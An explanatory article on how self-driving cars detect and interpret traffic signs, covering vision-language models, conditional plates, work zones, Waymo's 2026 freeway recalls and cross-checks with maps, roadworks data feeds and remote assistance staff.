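The main difficulty is that a clean drawing and a dusty sign at dusk may have very different features even when they show the same design. The network therefore has to learn from pairs of drawings and photographs, and the team has to test it on sign categories left out of that training. The network also has to give different features to signs that differ by one digit, which is difficult if it has learned mainly about shape and colour. Matching the overall design first and reading the number separately would reduce this problem.

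Matching also can't identify a sign without an official drawing, such as many American word signs.

### Learning from a few examples

If a team has a few photographs of a new sign, it can average their features and use the result in place of the drawing. This removes the mismatch between drawings and photographs, because the examples include real light, dirt and camera blur. Averaging five independent examples also reduces random variation to about 45% of that in a single example.

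Five photographs of one sign taken on one afternoon are not independent, and their average may represent the weather as much as the sign. A few examples are also too few to test a classifier. One that reads five separate signs correctly could still have a true accuracy as low as 55%. In Jaghouar and colleagues' search for rare signs, a classifier with one example of each rare category started with an F1 score of only 0.17.

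Drawings and examples work well together. The car can match a new sign to its drawing on the first day, save the images, and send them to staff for checking. Once staff have confirmed enough examples from different places, every car in the fleet can use the average of those examples.

Even without a match, the car can often infer the kind of rule from a sign's shape and colours. For a round sign with a red border, "unknown prohibition" is a much more useful output than "unknown", because the planner can then take into account that going on may be illegal. The separate colour and shape networks in Kirchheim and Ortmeier's system could supply this information.

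### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can describe a sign without choosing from a list. Shown the weight-limit sign, it might read "5.5 t" and explain that heavier vehicles may not pass. It is especially promising for word signs because they have no fixed set of designs.

Recognising symbols has been harder. Zero-shot scores on TS-1M were very low, but they came from older models choosing among fixed category names, so they are a poor guide to how well current models do when they can answer in their own words.

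Speed may also be a problem. Mishra and colleagues ran LENS-Net, a sign reader based on CLIP, and found it too demanding for the graphics processor of their small computer. On the main processor it handled 0.44 frames a second, or one every 2.3 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 63 m in that time, but in the earlier camera example it first reads a sign from 50 m away. A faster computer would reduce the delay. A remote data centre could run a larger model, but the car would then depend on its mobile connection.

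The most dangerous error is an invented reading, a specific answer that the image doesn't support. If the digits are too blurred to read, a model might still answer "60 km/h" because that limit is common on similar roads. A closed-set classifier can produce only the readings on its list, which engineers can test one by one.

A fair test of a current model would therefore need four groups of images: known signs, new signs, objects that aren't signs, and illegible signs. For each answer, testers would record whether the meaning was right, whether the model invented any text or number, and how long the car waited for a usable reply. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen most official designs, so the new signs would ideally be ones introduced after its training ended or fictional ones that follow the national code.

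The test also has to be large. If a model invents no readings for 50 unreadable signs, its true rate of invented readings could still be almost 6%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such signs without an error.

### Can general knowledge solve the problem?

One argument that a general model can read signs it was never taught is that signs are meant to be understood by people who may never have seen them before. A model with a driver's knowledge of roads and vehicles wouldn't need a complete list of signs. It could also use the surrounding scene to recognise that a decorative board belongs to a shop. On this view, the low zero-shot scores reflect older models and an artificial task, and better general models will fix most of the problem.

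One argument against relying on a model's general knowledge is that many signs are conventions. Nothing about a yellow-centred diamond suggests that a road has right of way, so people learn its meaning from a driving manual, and a model also has to learn it from somewhere. General knowledge also can't recover a digit that the camera didn't record, and it may encourage a plausible guess. A free-text answer has no obvious equivalent of the distance to a known category, so engineers still need a way to decide when to distrust it.

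The case against a slower model is weaker if it gives a second opinion than if it works alone and has to answer before the car reaches the sign. The detector in the base-rate example flags only about 5% of signs, and the slower model would read only those. Suppose it correctly dismisses 90% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real ones. Out of 100,000 signs, about 500 false alarms and 86 real ones would remain, and the share of real alarms would rise from 2% to 15%. The car could send those to remote assistance, at a rate of about six per 1,000 signs instead of 51. But the second model would also wrongly dismiss about 10 real new signs, in addition to the five that the detector missed. The planner should therefore still avoid speeding up because of a reading that the detector flagged, even if the second model dismissed the alarm.

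## Reading temporary and conditional signs

A car can identify every sign on a road correctly and still break the law, because the rule may depend on a small plate, the time of day, the lane or a line of cones. Roadworks combine these complications, and in 2026 they twice led Waymo to take its driverless taxis off American freeways.

### Plates that limit a sign

German road agencies often hang a plate below a speed limit sign to restrict how the limit applies. The same "80" sign could appear with different plates.

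| Plate | Meaning | What the car has to know |
|---|---|---|
| 22–6 h | Only at night | The local time |
| Lorry symbol | Only for lorries | Its own vehicle class |
| "Bei Nässe" | Only when the road is wet | The state of the road surface |
| 800 m | Starts in 800 m | The distance since the sign |
| 800 m between two arrows | Lasts for 800 m | The distance since the sign |

If the software misses the plate, it treats the limit as unconditional. On a motorway at noon, a car that misses "22–6 h" might brake to 80 km/h while the traffic behind it continues at 130 km/h. The last two plates differ only by a pair of small arrows, so software that reads only the text "800 m" can't determine where the limit starts.

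Plates are also harder to read than the signs above them. If the characters on a plate are 10 cm tall, the camera in the earlier example must be within 20 m to record them at 10 pixels, while the 25 cm digits on the sign reach that size at 50 m. Slowing from 100 to 80 km/h takes 42 m even with firm braking, so the car has to start braking before it can read whether the limit applies. The software could store "80, conditions unread" as a provisional reading, so that the planner can start slowing the car at 50 m and decide whether to continue when the plate becomes readable at 20 m.

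### Real signs that don't apply

A cropped image can't distinguish a speed-limit sticker on the back of a lorry from a road sign, but the sticker's motion usually can. If the car approaches an object at a closing speed $u$ from a distance $Z$, then after a time $t$ the object's width in the image has grown by a factor of

$$\frac{Z}{Z-u\,t}$$

When a car travelling at 25 m/s is 60 m from a sign on a post, the sign grows 71% wider in the camera image over the next second. If the car is 60 m behind a lorry travelling at 22 m/s, the gap closes at only 3 m/s, so a sticker on the back of the lorry grows 5% wider in that time.

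This test fails when the lorry is parked. The software also can't ignore every sign on a vehicle, because road crews mount real signs and lighted arrows on their trucks. So it has to identify the vehicle as well.

A stop sign pictured on a billboard is stationary like a real one, but it may be the wrong size. If a laser scanner measures the billboard as 80 m away, and the pictured sign is 60 pixels wide in a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the pictured sign is 60 × 80 / 2,000 = 2.4 m wide. No road agency puts up stop signs that large, but a life-size picture would pass this size check.

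A speed limit that applies only to an exit lane is posted on a real sign in a normal position, so the sign's size and motion don't show which lane it applies to. If the sign is on the wedge of ground between the exit and the main road, it is next to both. The car then has to use an arrow, the direction the sign faces or a map that assigns the sign to a lane.

### One closed ramp, step by step

Suppose a driverless car is traveling at 65 mph in the right-hand lane of an American freeway at night and plans to take the next exit. A road crew has tied a bag over the 65 mph speed limit sign. Further on, there is an orange roadworks warning sign with a "45 MPH" plate below it, a "RAMP CLOSED" sign, and a line of cones slanting across the exit lane.

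| Object | What the car should detect and read | What it should relate it to |
|---|---|---|
| Bagged sign | A speed limit, covered on purpose | The 65 it remembers or has on its map |
| Orange plate | "45 MPH", black on orange | The roadworks warning above it |
| Board | "RAMP CLOSED" | The next exit, which is on its route |
| Cones | Several separate cones | Each other, as one line across the exit lane |

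A sign that a road crew has covered with a bag is easy to mistake for one that is blocked from view. The crew has withdrawn the covered sign, but when a lorry hides a sign, the software should keep its earlier reading. A system that records only that a sign is fully hidden can't distinguish the two cases. A bag follows the sign's outline and stays in place as the car approaches, while a lorry or a branch shifts against the sign behind it.

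The colour of the 45 plate also shows whether the speed is advisory or a legal limit. In the American code, an orange plate under a warning sign gives an advisory speed, while a legal limit in roadworks appears on a white sign with the words SPEED LIMIT. Since the crew has withdrawn the 65 and the 45 is only advisory, the legal limit comes from another white sign or from state law. Driving at 45 is sensible either way, but if the software stores it as the legal limit, the car may keep to 45 for miles after the works end.

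Traffic cones have a meaning only as a group. If each cone stands 10 m further along the road and 1.2 m further to the left than the last, the line crosses a 3.6 m lane in three steps and closes it, but the same cones stacked on the verge leave the lane open.

The car then has to rank what it has read. The 1968 *Convention on Road Traffic*, the companion to the treaty on signs, puts an officer's directions above signals, signs and markings. Temporary signs and cones override the permanent layout, and everything on the road overrides the planned route. The car can't always follow the most restrictive instruction, because crews sometimes use cones to lead traffic across a solid line or into a lane that normally carries oncoming cars. A car that obeyed the solid line would get stuck there.

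In this scene, the car should drop the exit, slow to 45 and find another route. Any of these faults could put it on the closed ramp instead:

| Fault | Type |
|---|---|
| It finds neither the board nor the cones | Not seeing a sign |
| It reads "RAMP CLOSED" as "RAMP CLOSE" and matches it to a warning that a ramp is near | Misclassifying it |
| It assigns the board to the following exit | Misunderstanding what it requires |
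| It understands the closure but gives more weight to avoiding a slow lorry | Acting wrongly |

Two warnings should be safer than one, but glare or spray can hide both the board and the cones at once. If the car missed each in 5% of encounters, it could therefore miss both more often than the 1 in 400 expected if the misses were independent. A digital feed of roadworks could add a warning that doesn't depend on the camera, provided the road agency keeps it up to date.

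Cones are also a weak physical barrier. Along a closed lane, the American manual recommends spacing them no farther apart, in feet, than twice the speed limit in miles per hour. At 65 mph that is 130 feet (40 m), about eight times the length of a car, which leaves room to steer between two cones without touching either. Software that only avoids hitting objects can therefore treat a lane closed by cones as open.

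### What training on work zones added

Most driving datasets contain few roadworks. Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues (2024) at Carnegie Mellon University built a dataset of roadworks, described in *ROADWork Dataset*, with images and video from work zones in 18 American cities. People outlined the cones, barriers, signs, workers and vehicles, transcribed the text on the signs and wrote descriptions of the scenes. The researchers also used the videos to work out the path each car took.

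General-purpose open-vocabulary detectors, which search for any object a user names, did badly on work-zone objects. Training a detector on the ROADWork dataset raised average precision by 32.2 points. General-purpose vision-language models also described the scenes poorly. Fine-tuning them added 36.7 points on SPICE, a measure of how well the objects and relationships in a description match those in one written by a person. Giving the models a list of detected objects added another 3.9 points and reduced invented details.

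Reading the signs improved with a simpler change. When the researchers cropped each sign and enlarged it before running the text reader, the score rose by 14.2 points. The score is based on edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the text:

$$\text{score}=1-\frac{\text{edits}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

This score can be high even when the meaning is wrong. Changing "LEFT LANE CLOSED" to "RIGHT LANE CLOSED" takes four edits out of 17 characters, so a system that confused the two would still score 76%. A team should also count how often the car reads the lane, number or exit correctly.

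The dataset also tests whether a model can tell where to drive. With information about the work-zone objects, 53.6% of the predicted goals were within half a degree of the correct direction, 9.9 percentage points more than without it. Half a degree is 44 cm at 50 m, a fairly strict standard inside a lane narrowed by cones.

The gains are large enough to show that general-purpose models of the time lacked training on roadworks. They are weaker evidence about current models, which may describe such scenes much better without fine-tuning. The scores also count images or objects, so they don't measure how often a car enters a closed lane, which is the figure a fleet operator needs most.

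As with rare signs, a team can train a model on a modest collection of work zone examples and use it to find more. The researchers' model found work zones in other footage at 12.8 times the previous rate.

### From the words on a sign to a rule

A model might read every word on a sign and still be wrong about what a driver has to do. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested this with questions like those in a driving exam, some of them about pictures. Language models and vision-language models did well on basic traffic rules but much worse on questions involving numbers, complicated rights of way, sign variants and scene layout. Training on the questions helped, particularly with regulatory signs and decisions at intersections.

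At roadworks, a car has to compare times and distances and work out which lane a board refers to, and these are the areas where the models are weak. The car also has to notice the relevant sign for itself, whereas an exam question directs the model to it and usually offers a short list of answers.

*Driving by the Rules* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the real task with MapDR, a dataset of more than 10,000 video clips that people labelled with the rules on each traffic sign and the lanes those rules govern. A system has to extract each rule, including conditions such as permitted vehicles and hours, and then link it to the correct lanes on a map. Scoring the two steps separately shows which one failed. A system that extracted 90% of the rules correctly and linked 90% of those to the right lanes would get 81% of the rules completely right.

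Zhao and colleagues found that there was no common test of driving rules, and MapDR supplies part of one. Neither MapDR nor the exam measures how well a car resolves a conflict between a speed limit sign covered with a bag, an orange sign and a line of cones.

A team could test whether a system reads these signs correctly by using pairs of scenes that differ in one detail. The car might pass a "22–6 h" plate at noon and then at midnight, a 65 sign covered by a bag and then uncovered, or cones set across the lane and then stacked beside it. A system that responds only to the main sign gives the same answer both times, so it gets one scene in each pair right and scores 50%. If the team gives credit only when both answers are right, that system scores zero.

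### Waymo's first freeway recall

Waymo started driving on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, lists one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in Phoenix. In each, Waymo's cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures.

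On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a neighbouring lane and entered lanes with active construction. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall the 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver.

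In its NHTSA filing, Waymo says the defect arose because its system wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The form's separate field for the cause is blank. Waymo doesn't name the other hazards or say how many cars had each problem.

Waymo states that its cars failed to recognise the signs in the six April events. For the seven cars in May, the "and/or" makes it unclear whether they failed to recognise the signs. If each April event involved one car, recognition failed in between 6 and 13 of these 13 entries. Even "failed to recognise" could mean that the car never detected the board, misread it, or read it but didn't connect it with the ramp.

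According to NHTSA, Waymo's update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave avoiding them a higher priority, and lowered the cars' speed when they detect that they may be in one. Waymo also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in these zones and gave remote assistance staff more ability to help. Because the update changed recognition and priorities together, the cars' later behaviour couldn't be used to distinguish the effects of the two either.

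Waymo installed the update between 16 and 29 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Passengers returned on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, after software upgrades, simulation and testing, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo credited "advanced scene recognition" and routing changes.

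### How two faults produce the same entry

The "and/or" in the filing may be more than legal caution, because the two faults can combine. A planner typically compares the costs of its options. Suppose it gives staying in lane behind some hazard a cost $C_h$, gives driving in a closed lane a cost $C_z$, and believes with probability $p$ that the neighbouring lane is closed. It will enter that lane if

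$$p\,C_z<C_h$$

In this invented example, $C_h$ is 2, and a well-designed car would have a $p$ of 0.9 and a $C_z$ of 5.

| | $p$ | $C_z$ | $p\,C_z$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good recognition, good priorities | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | Stays out |
| Poor recognition | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | Enters |
| Poor priorities | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | Enters |
| Both slightly poor | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | Enters |

In the last row, correcting either number alone would keep the car out, since 0.9 × 3 is 2.7 and 0.6 × 5 is 3. Naming only one cause would then be misleading. Waymo can look up what its cars detected and how the planner weighed it, but the public filing contains neither.

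### Eleven more entries and a ban

After the June update, Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, Rivers reports, citing the next recall. In the first eight, the cars failed to correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

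On 6 November, Waymo made a change to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three of its cars entered lanes that a crew had marked with cones. Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Its spokesman told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and fixes that followed 18 May.

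In one of the two incidents the DMV cited, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The DMV dates this to 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, while the recall lists three cars entering coned lanes on 9 November. It is unclear from the press accounts whether these are the same event.

The other incident, on 6 November, happened during a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across every lane to hold back the traffic behind them. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by his first traffic break but slowing down anyway, because an officer swerving with the lights on probably didn't want to be overtaken. The Waymo tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Better sign reading could not have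 prevented this, because there was no sign and the patrol cars closed the road only by the way they moved.

Waymo stopped freeway service in its other American markets too, and on 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes a description of the cause as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the phrase to the DMV but links to Waymo's filing. If the phrase is Waymo's, the company gave poor recognition as a definite cause, whereas the June wording used "or". But cars can recognise a closed lane from cones and patrol cars as well as signs, so even this wording doesn't establish that they misread a sign.

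### What the incident counts can support

Waymo says the 11 incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it describes its recalls as "standard steps" in refining the technology. Its cars still make more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets. The DMV bases its case on the repeated entries themselves, which doesn't contradict Waymo's position.

Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence that such entries are safe. If one in 50 led to a collision, there would still be an 80% chance of seeing none in 11, and even at one in five the chance would be about 9%. Crash statistics are also inconclusive. At the time of the June recall, federal data listed only four incidents involving Waymo cars on or near Phoenix freeways, none of them in a construction zone, although Waymo's own list has six events there in April.

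It's also hard to tell whether the June update helped. Eleven entries in 40 days would be one for about every 180 closures if the fleet passed 50 a day, or one for about every 3,600 if it passed 1,000. Waymo's recall account doesn't include the number of closures passed. The fleet's exposure to closures was also changing, because Waymo enlarged its Californian service area in August and added freeways in Austin in September. The update may have made each car better at avoiding closures while the total number of entries stayed high.

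Waymo's two recalls list 24 entries, counting each April event as one car, and 15 of them fell on three days: 19 April, 18 May and 9 November. All the cars run similar software, so if one gets a closure wrong, the next probably will too. A fleet therefore needs a way to block a stretch of road for every car as soon as the first one makes a mistake there. The 15 entries may also represent only a few different layouts of signs and cones.

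As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix, and its cars remained off the freeways. CBS News reports that to get the ban lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without an entry to show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000. Repeated passes of the same closure would not be independent, so Waymo would have to vary the signs, the cones and the traffic around them.

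## Checking the camera against maps, road data and people

A misread sign can look normal in the image, so engineers compare the camera's reading with sources that fail for different reasons. Several of these sources are least reliable at roadworks, where the camera's readings most need checking.

| Source | What it adds | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stored map | Limits with no sign in view | The road has changed, or the software places the car on the wrong road |
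| Other cars' reports | Recent changes | Few cars have passed, or all make the same mistake |
| Roadworks feed | Warning of a closure miles ahead | The crew starts early or nobody updates the entry |
| Roadside transmitter | The limit now in force, lane by lane | The road has no transmitter, or the operator enters a wrong limit |
| Laser scanner (lidar) | A sign's position, size and direction | The car needs the number on the sign |
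| Remote assistance | A person's judgement | The answer comes too late, or the person can't see enough |

### What a stored map adds

A map can supply the speed limit when a lorry hides the sign. It can also supply implicit limits, which no sign shows as a number. TomTom, which sells maps, estimates that about 60% of European speed limits are implicit. The NDS Association, an industry body for map data, claims that a camera alone could never reach the 90% accuracy the EU requires.

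Both have a commercial interest in maps, and TomTom's 60% includes limits that begin at a town or motorway entry sign. A camera can read those signs, and the car then needs only the national rule to know the limit. The case for a map is stronger where the car has passed no sign, for example after it turns out of a car park.

Maps can also give the wrong speed limit. *ISA²* (2018) gives the example of a motorway beside a service road with a much lower limit, where a small error in satellite positioning matches the car to the wrong road. *Quality and Trust Indicators of Digital Road Infrastructure Data* (van de Sluis, Altgassen and Schackmann, 2025) points out that maps can omit the hours, vehicles or weather to which a limit applies.

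The map and the camera can give the same wrong speed limit. *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues, 2010) describes a car that leaves an 80 km/h road by an exit lane with a limit of 50. The map software still places the car on the main road and gives 80, and the camera reads an 80 sign meant for the main road. Any method that only weighs the two sources against each other will choose 80.

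Their system avoided this by also detecting lane changes. It ignored a limit with an exit plate unless the car moved into the exit lane, and once the car was there, it accepted only lower limits. It used the map's limit only when the last sign reading was old and no nearby road had a different limit. The system gave the right answer in several such situations on the road, but the researchers report no overall error rate. The rules also depend on reading exit plates, and the camera detected only about 80% of them.

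### When the map gives 50 and the camera reads 80

Bayes' rule shows how far a map should count against a camera. It multiplies the odds before the reading by the strength of the new evidence:

$$\frac{P(80\mid\text{reads }80)}{P(50\mid\text{reads }80)}=\frac{P(80)}{P(50)}\times\frac{P(\text{reads }80\mid 80)}{P(\text{reads }80\mid 50)}$$

*Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026) takes 95% as a typical rate for naming a sign correctly. If a camera reads 80-limit signs correctly at that rate and misreads 1% of 50-limit signs as 80, a reading of 80 is 95 times as likely at an 80-limit sign as at a 50-limit sign.

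The table assumes that the true limit is either 50 or 80. The starting chances are invented.

| Road | Chance of 80 before the reading | Odds after the reading | Chance of 80 after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old permanent sign | 0.1% | 0.095 to 1 | 8.7% |
| Road changed yesterday | 30% | 41 to 1 | 97.6% |

The map probably corrects a misreading on the old road, but it adds almost nothing on the changed road, because a camera without a map, starting from even odds, would already give 80 a probability of 99%.

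The second row also assumes that the car has information about the change. Without it, the car starts from the usual 0.1% chance that the limit is 80, raises it to only 8.7% after the camera's reading, and rejects a correct reading, so the map makes the result worse. With these error rates, the camera's reading is more likely to be right than the map once the chance that the limit has changed to 80 exceeds about 1%. At roadworks, the chance is easily higher than that, and Bargeton and colleagues note that temporary and variable limits are by definition missing from a stored map.

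The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the map gives 80 and the camera reads a temporary 50, the same calculation makes the car ignore a real limit where people are working beside the road.

### Reports from other cars

If a second car also read 80 on the old road, and its errors were independent of the first car's, the chance that the limit is 80 would rise from 8.7% to 90%. But cars with the same software may misread the same snow-covered digit, in which case the second reading adds little.

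Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues, some of them at Renault, simulated a fleet of cars that updates a map. When one car reports a difference from the map, a server requests sign detections from every car entering the area until the map is good enough. The simulation covered 1.2 km of city road with 33 signs, and each car missed 10% of them. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from about 0.75 with five cars to about 0.95 with more than 25, and levelled off at around 30 cars.

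In a separate 50-car comparison of methods for merging the reports, sorting the detections by sign type before grouping them by position raised the F1 score from 71% to 91%. Without that step, the software merged different signs on the same post.

The simulated cars missed signs at random, but on a real road a tree can hide a sign from every car, so a real fleet could need more than 30 journeys. If 1% of the cars on a road send reports, 30 reports take about seven hours on a road with 10,000 cars a day, but six days on one with 500. A closure that lasts one night would end before the map was complete. The first report is still useful as a warning that the map may be out of date.

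*High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) found that most projects that map roads this way cover lane lines and other features on the road surface, and only a few cover signs.

### Digital feeds of roadworks

A car can also learn about a closure from the agency that planned it. The Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) is a common American format for publishing the location and timing of roadworks. The U.S. Department of Transportation created it partly to get this information into automated vehicles.

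Forty work zone data feeds were active in June 2026, according to the U.S. DOT Volpe Center's *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026). The Connected Work Zones standard, a formal successor to the Work Zone Data Exchange, came out in 2025. Colorado was the first state to switch, and Massachusetts and Illinois now publish feeds in the new format.

In the Bayesian example, a notice of roadworks ahead from a feed can raise the starting chance from 0.1% to 30%, even if the notice doesn't include the temporary limit.

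A feed based on planned closures can still be wrong. If a closure planned for 9 pm starts at 8.30, cars get no warning for half an hour, and if the crew cancels it, cars make a needless detour. The National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025) explains that connected equipment at the site can show whether the work zone is operating and exactly where it is. But a missing entry isn't good evidence that a lane is open, so the software shouldn't use it to dismiss a line of cones.

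The Volpe Center also reports 187,000 downloads from its registry of feeds since 2020. The numbers of downloads and feeds don't show how many cars use the data or whether those cars enter fewer closed lanes.

### Roadside radio and laser returns

A roadside transmitter can send a limit before the sign comes into view, which is especially useful for electronic signs, whose limits change during the day. Van de Sluis and colleagues, at the Dutch research institute TNO, designed a system that compares the camera, the map and a radio message from the road operator, and looks for two that agree. It weights each source by its past record and by how plausible its current value is, so a limit of 30 on a motorway would get little weight. A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but the operator may still have entered the wrong limit.

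The sources need to be weighted because a plain majority vote is less reliable at roadworks. If the camera, map and radio message are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are right 97% of the time. But at a new roadworks limit the map is wrong, so the vote is right only when the camera and radio message are both right. That happens 81% of the time, compared with 90% for the camera alone.

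The TNO team planned to test its design on motorways around Eindhoven. It would deliberately send some false messages, and the driver would control the speed. The team's 2025 paper contains no results.

Lidar can confirm that a reflective board of the right size faces the road, because a sign's reflective surface returns laser light strongly and stands out from its background even at night. It can't reliably read the number, though. A scanner that measures every 0.1° places its points 9 cm apart at 50 m, which puts only about three rows of points on a digit 25 cm tall. Lidar could also help the car recognise a sign that a crew has covered with a bag, because the board would still be there but would no longer reflect strongly. A badly worn sign also reflects weakly, so a weak return doesn't prove that anyone has withdrawn the sign.

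### What to do when the sources disagree

The car still needs a rule for acting on conflicting readings.

| Rule | Where it works well | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take the stricter reading | A possible lower limit near workers | Needless braking for signs that don't apply |
| Trust the newer source | A recent change to the road | One fresh misreading overrules a good map |
| Slow down | A sign that may become readable closer up | Faster traffic behind |
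| Ask remote assistance | A car that can wait | Staff time and delay |
| Stop | A road that may be closed | Blocked traffic, or a crash from behind |

If a car always obeys the lowest speed limit its sources report, each added source can make it drive too slowly more often. If each source independently gives a limit that is too low 3% of the time, the car drives too slowly 3% of the time with one source and 8.7% of the time with three.

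Following this rule can be dangerous even when the camera makes no mistakes. Pashkevich, Burghardt and colleagues (2023), in *Phantomatic Road Works in Poland*, found signs that cut the limit from 120 km/h to 70–80 km/h for roadworks that didn't exist. Cars passed them at an average of 113 km/h. If a driverless car obeyed a 70 km/h sign there, a car 60 m behind it, travelling at that average speed, would close the gap in five seconds unless its driver reacted.

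Trusting the newer source would give the same result, because the temporary sign is newer than the map. The EU's speed-assistance rules also give numerical signs on the road precedence over any other information in the car (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). A driverless car can't legally ignore a sign just because it looks pointless, but it can slow gradually and report the sign for checking.

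The severity of each possible mistake can also determine how much evidence the car needs before it speeds up. If driving at 80 in a 50 zone is 20 times as bad as driving at 50 in an 80 zone, the car should speed up only when the chance that the limit is 80 exceeds 95%. That chance is 97.6% for the road that was changed yesterday, which is high enough, but only 90% for the old road, even after a second car's report.

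At 80 km/h instead of 100, a car's camera has 25% longer to read the same sign, so slowing down is usually the best first response, provided the car begins early enough to brake gently.

A self-driving car should stop when the only way forward may lead into a closed road, but a stopped car can be a hazard too. Waymo's cars got stuck during emergencies at least six times in the months before March 2026, and police or firefighters had to move them, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026). In one case, a car could not get past traffic slowed by a fire on a Californian freeway, even with remote assistance. A highway patrol officer drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call. The stopping rule should therefore specify where the car should stop, such as a shoulder or side street, and how emergency crews can move it.

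### Making signs easier for cars

Road agencies can prevent some disagreements, and Part 5 of the American manual contains suggestions for doing so. The Maryland Department of Transportation's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2024) calls the manual the first American regulatory standard to guide agencies on preparing roads for automated vehicles.

Most of Part 5 is advice, and it doesn't require agencies to adapt their roads. The text in the Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* addresses several problems that cameras have:

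| Problem for the car | What Part 5 suggests |
|---|---|
| A limit for one lane appears to cover the next | Show clearly which lane or road each sign governs |
| LED signs flicker on camera | Consider the refresh rate |
| Cones are hard to detect at night | Use wider reflective bands or closer spacing |
| The end of the roadworks is unclear | Put up an END ROAD WORK sign |
| Signs are worn or no longer needed | Repair or replace them promptly, and remove extras |

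These suggestions include few numbers. Part 5 sets no minimum refresh rate for LED signs, and it leaves maintenance levels outside the manual's scope. An agency could follow Part 5 and still have many signs that a camera can't read.

States must adopt the national manual as their legal standard. Texas published its edition of Part 5 in November 2025, and California's edition is Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026). Part 5 is optional, so a state's adoption of it doesn't show that any signs have changed. Part 5 cites research showing that certain pavement markings help automated vehicles, but it doesn't claim the same for signs.

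The most direct change to a sign is to add a machine-readable code. The code must be invisible to people, so an ordinary colour camera may not record it either, and the car may need an infrared camera. Part 5 includes no trial results for these codes.

The number of squares in a code also limits how far away a camera can read it. The smallest standard QR code is 21 squares wide. The camera in the earlier example can read a sign's digits from 50 m, but if it needs three pixels per square, it could read a QR code that fills a 0.75 m sign only from within 24 m. A grid of eight squares by eight would be readable from 62 m but could hold only 64 bits, enough for a sign type and a number but little else. Somebody could also copy a code onto a false sign. A digital signature wouldn't prevent this unless the signed data included the sign's location, and that would require a code with more squares.

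### What remote staff need

Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars in February 2026. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, which is enough if requests are brief and spread out. If a large closure made 200 cars request help at once and each request took an agent five minutes, the last cars would wait ten minutes.

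Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that these workers advise the car but don't steer it, and that the car can reject their suggestions. Their advice can also be wrong. One worker told a car in Austin to pass a school bus that had its lights flashing. How Waymo designs the car's requests for help affects how often workers make such mistakes.

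The agent needs to see the sign as clearly as the car did. If the software shrinks the video from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide to save data, a sign 30 pixels wide becomes 10 pixels wide, and the agent can't read the number. The car should also send a full-resolution crop of the sign. It should include the last few seconds of video too, because the car may have already passed the relevant sign.

Getting an answer from the agent also takes time. Blasting News reports that Waymo puts the communication delay at about 150 milliseconds for American staff and 250 for staff abroad. A car at 65 mph travels 7 m in 250 milliseconds. If the agent needs ten seconds to understand the scene and answer, the car travels 290 m. A car that reads a "RAMP CLOSED" board from 50 m away and then asks about it will pass the ramp before the answer arrives.

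The wording of the question also matters. An agent who sees "Is the way clear?" may look for obstacles and answer yes because a car can fit between the cones. "Do these cones close the right-hand lane?" covers the fact the car is missing, and the agent should be able to answer yes, no or can't tell. Showing the agent the car's guess first could make them more likely to agree with it. A company can test both effects by showing agents recorded scenes with known answers.

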